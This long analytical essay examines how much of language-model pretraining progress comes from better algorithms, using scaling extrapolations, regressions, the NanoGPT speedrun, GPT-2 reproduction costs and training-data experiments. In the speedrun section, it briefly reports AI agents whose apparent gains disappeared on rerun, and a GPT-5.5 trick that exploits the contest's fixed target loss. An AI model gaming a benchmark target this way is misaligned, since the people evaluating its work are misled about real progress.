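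These multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first part accounts for 72% of the total and the first two together for 88%. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, or a halving time of 11 months. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for the rest.

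If they are right, how much a developer gained from a decade of research depended heavily on how much compute it used, and one that kept training small models would have missed most of the progress. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

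The total compares a transformer with a hypothetical LSTM. A transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would be equivalent to an LSTM trained with 3,360 times as much, or 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 140 times the compute of GPT-3 and roughly 400 million times that of the largest LSTM in the experiments. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same fits imply that a modern transformer could match it with about 365 times less compute.

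Over such a distance, small errors in the slope become enormous. The gap between the modern transformer's exponent and the LSTM's is 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if it is 25% smaller or larger, a change of only 0.0065:

| Gap between exponents | Total, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed | Total, holding the coefficient A fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0195 | 485 | 17 |
| 0.026 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
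| 0.0325 | 35,860 | 2.16 million |

The middle column is the fairer test. It keeps the loss the team measured at 10^16 FLOP and changes the slope of the line from there. The last column also changes the predicted losses within the range of the experiments, where the measurements already rule out large errors. Even in the middle column, the total varies by a factor of 74. The totals are less sensitive to the choice of irreducible loss, changing relatively little for values between 1.6 and 2.2.

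The statistical error in the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, much smaller than 0.0065. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.001 would move the total to roughly 2,600 or 5,000, depending on the direction. But this error only measures how well a straight line fits these particular models. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the dataset to matter more.

The paper's first version, from November 2025, extrapolated a total gain of 6,930. The revision roughly halved that total, even though it raised the measured gain at small scale by a quarter, from 6.3 to 7.9, and the gain predicted by multiplication from 16.7 to 21.7.

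### Is the LSTM baseline fair?

The case for a growing gain rests on the LSTM's exponent, which the experiments measured using small LSTMs with a single layer of at most 384 units. The best LSTMs that Google trained on One Billion Word in 2016 had two layers of 8,192 units each. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, but these LSTMs performed worse at every scale tested and had a lower exponent. Using one layer therefore didn't handicap the LSTM within that range, though it may still be the wrong choice for a model a million times larger.

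The vocabulary is a bigger concern. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the embedding table has 19.3 million parameters, 94% of the total in the largest LSTM. In the largest transformer, the table's share is less than half. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their parameter counts because including them obscured the trend. In a much wider LSTM, the recurrent part would hold most of the parameters, since it grows with the square of the width while the table grows in proportion to the width. There is no strong reason to expect the slope measured on these narrow LSTMs to hold for much wider ones.

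The passages are only 128 tokens long, which favours the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs keep up with transformers early in the context and fall behind later. On passages of a thousand tokens or more, the transformer's advantage would probably be larger at every level of compute. However, another setting puts the LSTM at a disadvantage. Its training signal could pass back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limits what it can learn about connections between tokens farther apart.

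Tuning may also affect the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with another group's results of 0.092 to 0.106, obtained with the same tokenizer and similar text. But Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that a thorough search for good settings at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and careful retuning had already made the LSTM competitive again once, in 2017.

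Larger LSTMs provide a rough check. On One Billion Word, Google's best single LSTM reached a perplexity of 30.0 with 1.04 billion parameters, and two years later Baevski and Auli's transformer reached 25.2 with 331 million. Both trained on the same text, and its sentences are shuffled, so a longer memory gives no advantage. The transformer therefore also leads at a much larger size than Gundlach and colleagues tested, and its lead doesn't depend only on distant text. But this transformer also had other improvements, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether the lead grows with compute.

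### How the estimates compare

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also separates advances that depend on compute from those that don't. Gundlach and colleagues report that it puts the transformer's gain over the LSTM at 20 to 50 times near 10^19 FLOP, well above the scale of their own runs. The two studies agree if 10^19 FLOP is the LSTM's compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a Retro transformer could match that LSTM with 40 times less compute, which is within the range. If 10^19 FLOP is instead the transformer's compute, the LSTM would need about 130 times as much, which is well outside it. Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments covered smaller changes, including rotary position encodings, for which they measured a gain of 1.7 times, compared with 1.44 in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

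The 7.9 figure agrees with Ho and colleagues' 7.2 to 9.6 mostly by coincidence, since it is for a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP and their headline figures are for 10^25. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves held up to 10^25 FLOP, the transformer's gain over an LSTM would be nearly 50,000 times. Neither study can settle this disagreement. Ho and colleagues' equation allows only a fixed percentage reduction in loss, and their dataset has few large models of any kind, while Gundlach and colleagues would have to extend a line across eight orders of magnitude. There is good evidence for a gain of roughly 5 to 10 times in small models and reasonable evidence that the gain grows with compute, but its size at the scale of modern training runs is close to unknown.

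## Whether the gains came in jumps or as a steady trend

The historical record would look much the same whether the eight-month halving time in the compute needed to reach a given performance came from a constant supply of new ideas or from a single idea. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, that one idea can save more and more compute for years, as long as training runs keep growing.

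People arguing about whether progress was steady often mix up three questions: whether the best published loss fell smoothly, whether compute-equivalent gains arrived at an even rate, and whether a few inventions account for most of the total gain. The answers can differ. The best published loss can drop suddenly because somebody trained a much larger model with old methods, and a steady rate of gain can come from one invention.

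### The record loss fell in steps

On WikiText-103, the record perplexity fell from 37.2 at the start of 2018 to 10.81 in 2019, a drop of 1.24 nats. Two models, Baevski and Auli's transformer and the largest Megatron model, account for about two thirds of that drop. The improvements in between were each a tenth of a nat or less.

But that is poor evidence about methods, because the Megatron model also used far more compute and training text. Ho and colleagues designed their equation to subtract those effects.

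### Why the regression can hardly detect a jump

Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by fitting their preferred equation with separate halving times for models published before and after the start of a chosen year. They tried every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

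The 2017 result may stem from the sparse data from before 2017, because a few unusual models can change the estimated rate for the early years a lot. The transformer also dates from 2017, but it is a less likely cause. The earliest GPT-type transformer in the dataset is Baevski and Auli's, from September 2018, so if transformers had caused the difference, a cutoff at the start of 2018 should have shown it just as clearly, and it didn't. With five cutoffs, there is also a fair chance that one will stand out by luck.

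The test looks for a lasting change in the rate of progress, not a sudden gain followed by a return to the old rate. A steady trend can fit such a jump well. Suppose methods did not improve between 2012 and 2023 except on one day halfway through, when the compute needed for any given loss fell by a factor of 2,000. If researchers published models evenly over the eleven years, the straight line that best fits the logarithm of the gain would imply that the compute needed halved every 8.0 months, and it would account for 75% of the variation.

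The preprint's coefficients imply that each doubling of compute lowers loss by 0.045 nats. At that rate, that line would typically be off by about 0.12 nats, while the losses of individual models differ from the equation's predictions by 0.22 nats. A large dataset spread evenly over time could still reveal the jump, but this dataset has few models from the years before the jump.

Another check is to leave out transformers and see whether other improvements were enough to sustain the trend. Ho and colleagues did this and got a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset. But leaving out transformers roughly halved the data, and the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

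A halving time is the inverse of a rate, so no progress would make it infinite rather than zero. That interval therefore combines resampled datasets in which methods improved very fast with others in which they got worse. The data don't establish even the direction of progress among the other designs, so the 8.8-month halving time shouldn't count as support for either side.

More recent data have not solved the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, notes that better algorithms could change how much capability each increase in compute adds. The compute needed for a given capability might then fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. The paper had too little data to test this, so its estimates assume that the rate of progress is the same at every scale.

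### How one invention can look like a steady trend

Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves show how a single change can keep producing gains. On those curves, the removable loss is A × C^(−α), with a different A and α for each design. Let C be the compute used for a transformer, and C′ the compute that an LSTM would need for the same loss. Then:

A_LSTM × C′^(−α_LSTM) = A_trans × C^(−α_trans)

Solving this for the gain, C′/C, gives:

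gain = K × C^p, where p = α_trans/α_LSTM − 1

K is a constant. With the fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, p is about 0.39, so the gain is a power of the compute. Now let compute grow exponentially over time, C = C₀ × e^(ht):

gain = K × C₀^p × e^(pht)

The transformer's gain over an LSTM now grows exponentially with time too, although the transformer has not changed since the first year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year. Because the gain scales as compute to the power 0.39, it would grow about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 15 months, with no further invention.

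In an example of this kind from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train the same type of model every year, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, and increase only the compute. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% each year. (The rounded exponents above give nearly 75%, but raising the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.069 would remove most of the difference.) If the gain is 100 in the first year, it is 163 in the second and about 700 in the fifth.

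Compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the same models have a gain of 2 in the first year and in the fifth, a growth rate of 0%. Both descriptions are correct because the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. A recent reference is usually more useful, since a developer who wants to know how much next year's methods will save would otherwise train a recent model, not a giant LSTM.

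Ho and colleagues found that algorithms' share of the improvement in performance had shrunk over time. They considered whether this was because the transformer had been a pivotal advance followed by less significant ones, but thought faster growth in compute was a better explanation, because algorithmic progress had, if anything, sped up slightly after 2018. That argument is weaker if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, because the estimated rate could then have held up after 2018 even if nobody had invented anything else.

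*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and calls the eight-month doubling time mostly an artefact of this effect. That is possible but not established. Growth in the transformer's advantage alone gives a doubling every 15 months, so the rest of the estimated progress would have to come from the initial jump when transformers replaced LSTMs, from other improvements, or from errors in the estimate.

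### The case for a few large inventions

On a logarithmic scale, the change from the LSTM to the transformer makes up 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total, or about 8.5 of its 11.7 doublings. Even if many small improvements account for the whole difference between that total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total, the change to the transformer would still make up 59% of the larger total.

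Ho and colleagues attribute only about 20% of the gains to the transformer. Much of the disagreement with higher estimates comes from their equation, which can attribute any growth in the transformer's advantage to the passage of time rather than to the transformer itself.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures and optimisers have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year. The estimate allows for a gain of up to 3 times from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 times from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 times from other tricks. It excludes better data and the methods that made long contexts practical. These are rough guesses, and the essay's author admits to never having trained language models.

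How concentrated the gains look also depends on what counts as one invention. The LSTM in the experiments had no attention, layer normalisation or position encoding, and the transformer that replaced it had all three.

The more serious weakness is the long extrapolation from small models. In his post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of changes, but he objects that how fast the gain grows with scale might differ between small and large scales. In Gundlach and colleagues' own sensitivity tests, however, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together always made up most of the total gain.

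### The case for many small ones

In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers many "compute multipliers", most of which improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. About eight improvements by a factor of 1.2 would produce the fourfold annual gain he guessed, if their effects multiplied fully. Companies have little reason to publish such improvements, and experiments on published methods would miss the unpublished ones.

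There are two good reasons to doubt the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined small improvements, they saved much less compute than the separate gains implied. Amodei's multipliers also include better use of hardware, which is easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, sees the figure drop to 40% because of new connection problems, and works hard to get it back to 60%. Its engineers might reasonably claim a 1.5-fold gain, but the number of operations needed for a given loss has not changed. (Contestants racing to train a small GPT-2-style model once gained 9% in speed just by installing a newer version of their software.)

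Some small gains also fade in larger models. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. An improvement that saves 20% in a test run may save nothing in the full-scale run.

Better training text is a more convincing source of accumulated gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment with seven public recipes for building and training a transformer and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and the text ranges from a copy of GPT-2's training data to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web pages. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP, keeping the tokenizer and context length the same.

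Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They then calculated how much compute each change had saved:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Newer training text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

All of these models are transformers, so the gains come on top of the switch from LSTMs. Together, the gains correspond to a halving time of about 18 months. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 44, about three times the measured total. This is further evidence that this method exaggerates progress.

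The gains were uneven. Models trained on the Pile, a more varied collection from 2020, did worse than models trained on the older copy of GPT-2's data. The NeoX recipe also did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, though that may be noise in the tests. Still, no single year or technique dominates the improvement the way the transformer dominates Gundlach and colleagues' total.

The experiment may overstate how much better text helps frontier models. A small model has little capacity to spare, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large model may learn more from a bigger, less filtered collection. The experiment may also understate the gains from improvements to the models themselves. Many of these improvements kept training stable or fit longer contexts into memory, which made very large runs possible but saves little compute in small ones.

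### How fast methods improved at fixed compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), written by J. Tillman for a research organisation, asks how fast methods would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. Tillman used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare two totals for 2017 to 2025:

| Training compute | Total gain | Halving time |
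|---|---|---|
| Growing as it did historically | 21,400 | about 7 months |
| Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155 | about 13 months |

Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so the halving time would be far longer without that change. The rate also depends on the fixed level of compute chosen. The revised paper roughly halved its total for 2023, so the exact figures are out of date, but the two rates would still differ.

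Tillman also argues that the gains from mixture-of-experts models grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had treated them as a fixed twofold saving, but one later study estimated a saving of 20 times at 10^20 FLOP and another estimated 7 times at 10^22. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving increases with scale. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite Tillman and accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might depend on scale. They kept the twofold estimate because the newer methods fall outside the period they studied.

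If mixture-of-experts models follow this pattern, they are another invention of the same kind as the transformer. Progress would then consist of occasional large steps, each of which saves more compute as training runs grow.

Larger runs could also make such inventions easier to find. In a small test, a better method may lose to an old one that researchers have tuned for years. Tillman points out that in 2026 even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. The Chinchilla correction partly supports this. Following Kaplan and colleagues' advice wasted almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers corrected it fairly soon after it started to waste a lot. Finding the mistake also required many expensive training runs.

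### What to expect if compute growth slows

The two views make very different predictions in their pure forms. The table assumes an eight-month halving time for steady progress, and uses the exponent of 0.39 for a world in which the transformer was the only invention:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from steady invention | Yearly gain over an LSTM from the transformer alone |
|---|---|---|
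| 4.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| None | 2.8-fold | None |

The truth is probably between these columns. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so slower growth in compute would probably slow steady invention too. Even if no large invention followed the transformer, better training text and smaller changes would continue to save some compute.

Tillman thinks the evidence could raise or lower expectations. Past progress at fixed compute now looks slower, at 13 months per halving instead of eight, which suggests progress would be slow if compute stopped growing. But if each level of compute makes different inventions worthwhile, the number researchers found at earlier levels is a poor guide to how many remain at the current one.

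This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Tillman discusses one that would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. Its designers expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed halved every 13 months instead, it would match a run of only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Tillman concludes that such a cap would be more effective than its designers expect, so they would have less need to restrict research as well. The opposite policy, restricting research while runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP, would be less effective, because large gains would become easy to notice.

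Both conclusions assume that results about pretraining loss also apply to what finished models can do. Tillman thinks reasoning training probably helps large models more than small ones, but admits there is no conclusive evidence.

Some evidence already counts against the pure one-invention view. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data explained this more easily than gains that depend on scale. However, he was observing finished products, which also receive training after pretraining. A better test for pretraining alone would be to compare each year's new methods with the same recent transformer at the same compute. The gain should keep growing at the eight-month rate if progress is steady, but hardly grow if progress came mostly from the transformer.

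## Retraining models to a fixed loss

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with published scores by retraining the models themselves. They pick a test text and a target loss, train one model to that loss with an old recipe (the design, optimiser and settings) and another with a new recipe, and compare how much compute each run used. Because both runs end at the same loss, the researchers don't have to extrapolate a scaling law to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed.

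Researchers who retrain models can use the same test text, tokenizer and method of counting compute for every run. The comparison doesn't use publication dates, so they can't mistake growth in training runs for better methods, and it doesn't matter whether the best laboratories also use the most data. Gundlach and colleagues did their ablations this way. But a result holds only at the scale tested, and it depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each recipe. If many people spend years tuning towards one loss, they may find tricks that work only for that loss.

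### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented example is a public contest. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy used his training program llm.c to reproduce the smallest GPT-2 model (about 124 million parameters) in 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) set the rules of the contest, which is to reach the same loss faster on the same hardware. The target is 3.28 nats per token (a perplexity of 26.6) on held-out text from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages.

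Contestants may change the network, the optimiser, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training or test tokens. Runs of identical code end at slightly different losses, so contestants must repeat their runs enough times to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. In June it stood at 77.34 seconds, according to a social-media post by Wang (2026). Four of the largest steps were:

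| Record | Main change | Time in minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (June 2024) | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 (October 2024) | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 (October 2024) | New activation function, normalised queries and keys, different starting values, padded embedding table | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 12 (November 2024) | FlexAttention, with sequences of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |

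Together these four multiply to a factor of 3.8. The other 77 improvements average less than 3% each.

Record 2 combined tuning with a technique other researchers had published years before. Record 5 combined changes to how the network learns with a purely engineering change, padding the embedding table to round its size up to one the chips handle efficiently. For record 12, the contestant mostly adopted a newly released software library for computing attention.

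Muon was a real invention. At each training step, every matrix of parameters gets an update, and a few strong directions usually dominate it. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong. If the update is G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths (singular values), Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. Computing that exactly would take too long, so Muon scales the matrix down and applies a polynomial five times, which changes each strength s to

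3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts at 0.1 ends at about 0.71, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at about 0.68, which nearly eliminates the ninefold difference between them. Jordan and colleagues estimate that Muon gets about 1.5 times as much from each training token as Adam, the usual optimiser, and adds less than 2% to the running time.

### Less arithmetic or faster arithmetic

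The contest measures seconds, so a record can come from lower-precision numbers or better code without saving any arithmetic.

Most of the speed-up seems to have come from training on fewer tokens. Karpathy's baseline processed 10 billion tokens, which is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND rule. In early 2025, when the record was three minutes, *Modded-NanoGPT* reported a count of 0.73 billion. Training time had fallen 15-fold and the token count nearly 14-fold, so the time per token had hardly changed.

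Hans Gundlach came to a similar conclusion in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). He had AI coding tools estimate the operations behind each record, and found that everything other than saved arithmetic contributed a net factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. In three early records, spreading Muon's work across the GPUs, installing newer software and lowering the precision of some numbers sped up training by a combined factor of 1.33. If his estimate is right, other changes made the chips less efficient and cancelled most of that gain.

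There was also less engineering left to do by 2024, because llm.c already used fast attention code and 16-bit arithmetic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out more generally that such optimisations have a limit, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

### What rate the speedrun implies

A 33-fold speed-up in 23 months means training time halved every 4.6 months on average. This rate doesn't measure how quickly researchers were discovering new methods, because the baseline was a 2019 design and the contestants spent the first months catching up with existing methods.

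In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Of the total speed-up by then, ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the records set after January 2025.

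The labour cost of improvements rose at about the same time. METR used interviews with two leading contestants, and an AI model's estimates for the rest, to put the cost of each 1% speed-up at roughly $200 before record 19 and $2,500 (about 16 hours of work) afterwards. The early improvements were cheap because other people had already done the research. These estimates are very uncertain, but the increase is large enough that it is probably real.

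There are two reasonable ways to allow for the catching up. Gundlach spreads the whole gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives a factor of about 1.6 a year, or a halving time of 17 to 18 months. The other is to ignore the early records and start from record 19, in January 2025. Training time fell by 57% between then and April 2026, a halving time of about 12 months. Both halving times are longer than the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated, but their estimate, unlike the speedrun, did not hold the training text fixed.

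The rules also exclude better tokenizers. In January 2025 a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99, but the run didn't count because it used a different tokenizer, which nearly halved the vocabulary without shortening the average token.

### Tricks that only work in the race

Some of the savings would be of little use outside the contest. The rules let contestants evaluate with any length of context, and at least two record-setting runs let the model attend to more earlier text during the final test. More context lowers the loss, as it did historically, so training can stop sooner.

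The margins are also thin. Records 22 to 25 turned out to have an average loss of about 3.281, slightly above the target. The organisers hadn't required a statistical test for these records because they changed only the engineering.

METR's experiments with AI agents show how easily noise and narrow tricks can look like progress. METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on record 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran their final programs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, though the contest's maintainer would have rejected part of those gains. One trick by GPT-5.5 stops updating part of the network once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target. This saves half a percent of the time in this race, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants the best model and so has no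 target loss.

### Do the gains shrink in larger models?

The speedrun also has a track for a 350-million-parameter model with a target loss of 2.92, which llm.c took 5.8 hours to reach. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the recipe from the small track and reached the target in 29.3 minutes. That was a 12-fold speed-up, compared with 15-fold for the small model at the time. By April, contestants had tuned the recipe for the larger model and cut the time to 24.5 minutes, a 14-fold speed-up, while the small track's record had not changed. Much of the gap between the two speed-ups in January was therefore due to a lack of tuning for the larger model.

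The measured speedup was smaller in a larger model. The October 2024 recipe trained the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it matched the largest GPT-2's benchmark score for $233 instead of $576, a factor of 2.5. The two factors aren't strictly comparable, because the second is based on a benchmark score and nobody had tuned the recipe for the larger model. Jordan and colleagues expect some of the speedrun's methods to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

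A more careful study, of optimisers alone, also found gains that shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten optimisers in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues suspected that AdamW had been tuned too little in those comparisons, so they tuned every optimiser separately. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so comparisons partway through a run can be misleading.

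The 1.4-fold gain is close to the speedrun's own estimate for Muon, which makes the decline at larger sizes more believable. But extrapolating the decline much further would be a mistake. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger models, still chose Muon, perhaps because they measured a gain at their scale or wanted its lower memory use.

By 2026, optimisers differed only slightly at small scale. The speedrun has a track that counts training steps instead of seconds, so the speed of the code does not affect the comparison. Prime Intellect, an AI company that had agents work on this track, reported results of 2,930 and 2,990 steps in May, a difference of 2%.

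Small experiments can also make a good method look bad. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues retrained small GPT-style models and got a combined gain of up to 3.5 times from methods they had classed as independent of compute. The methods they expected to help mainly at large scale made their smallest models worse, and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A race at 124 million parameters would probably have excluded some methods that large models need.

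### The falling price of GPT-2

Karpathy has also tracked the cost of reproducing the largest GPT-2 model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. In a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted, he calculated that training the model in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000, using 32 TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

| Year | Training run | Hours | Approximate cost | Measure of equal performance |
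|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 | $43,000 | the reference |
| 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c | 24 | $672 | HellaSwag |
| 2025 | nanochat, first version | 12 | $290 | slightly better than GPT-2 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, improved | 3.04 | $73 | CORE |

Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the 2024 figure, based on a rental price of $28 an hour for eight H100s. Karpathy's later project, nanochat, is a small program that trains a complete chatbot. Willison's *nanochat* gives the estimate for the program's first version, based on a rental price of $24 an hour. Many of the program's improvements since then came from the speedrun.

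In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy reports that the cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, with each year's cost about 40% of the previous year's. He credits hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

Performance in this series is measured by benchmark score rather than loss. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and CORE combines 22 tests. One reason for not using loss is that the original GPT-2 trained on OpenAI's unreleased WebText, while the reproductions trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Loss on either text would favour the model that trained on it. A benchmark avoids that bias but introduces another, because developers can choose training text that suits the benchmark. Gundlach cautions that FineWeb-Edu may just be closer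 to what HellaSwag tests, rather than better text in general.

He also tried to break down the fall in cost between 2019 and llm.c. He divides a starting cost of $50,000 by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, which gives $1,667. The actual cost was $672, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for better use of the chips (he gives 2.25). But he took the speed of an H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the chip's ordinary peak for 16-bit arithmetic. With the ordinary peak, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 5.5, and the remainder rises to 4.5. He warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

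METR compares Whitfill's and Gundlach's estimates. Whitfill estimates that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019, while Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75-fold. Both estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27 to 41 over seven years. They therefore disagree almost entirely about engineering, which contributed a factor of around 20 by Whitfill's estimate and 2 or 3 by Gundlach's.

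If hardware accounts for a factor of 5.5 to 11 in Karpathy's 600-fold reduction, software, algorithms and training text together account for a factor of 55 to 110. That is a halving time of about 12 to 15 months, which still includes gains from software engineering.

### Fixing the recipe and changing the text

In March 2026, switching to a different training dataset cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a larger reduction than most new optimisers achieve. The speedrun's rules would not have allowed this change.

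Unlike the speedrun, DataComp-LM (2024) fixed the training recipe and asked participants to select the best training set from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. The organisers built their own set using a small classifier that scored each page for quality. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from that set performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tests, but took 6.6 times less compute to train.

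Better text accounts for only part of that saving. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is so far past the Chinchilla-optimal point that it would look inefficient in any comparison of training compute. DataComp-LM's comparisons between training sets under its own fixed recipe are a fairer test of how much better text helps.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, varied the recipe and the text separately. At 10^19 FLOP, they attributed a 12-fold saving between 2019 and 2025 to newer text and a 3.7-fold saving to newer recipes. They calculated the savings as follows:

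1. For a given recipe and text, they trained models of several sizes at each of five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and used the loss on held-out text to find the best size for each budget.
2. They plotted the benchmark scores of those models against compute.
3. They took the score that the older version reached at some budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer version reached it. The ratio of the two budgets is the saving.

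Models trained on the 2025 text needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the loss that took 10^19 FLOP with the 2019 text, a 12-fold saving in compute. Running out of 2019 text is unlikely to explain the difference, because a 10^19 FLOP run needs about 6 billion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and the 2019 collection has about 9 billion.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That is hard to reconcile with a joint saving of only about 15-fold. If the 12-fold figure applies to the 2019 recipe, modernising the recipe as well made training on the 2025 text only about 25% faster. Roughly additive scores don't imply that compute savings multiply, and the savings are the relevant measure of algorithmic progress.

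The experiment has weaknesses that could change the 12-to-3.7 split:

- Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have rewarded different text.
- One reader objected that they should have compared perplexities. The choice matters, since the NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the tests at the largest budget but better when they measured loss on FineWeb-Edu.
- The learning rate was the only setting that they tuned with much care. For the newest recipe, OLMo-2, they could use settings that its developers had published for small models.
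- They trained each combination in the full grid of recipes and texts only once, so they can't separate interactions from noise there.

They also caution against extrapolating the gain from text. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, which limits how much better they can get. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it dozens of times. This affects frontier developers most, since they train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens.

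The joint rate for text and recipe is 1.57-fold a year, about half the threefold rate that Ho gives for pretraining. One reason is that the runs were small, and Patel and Han point out that they also left out better tokenizers and new sources of text. Their tests also differ from Ho's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the gains divide between text and recipe in small models than about the total rate.

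### Better text or better use of it

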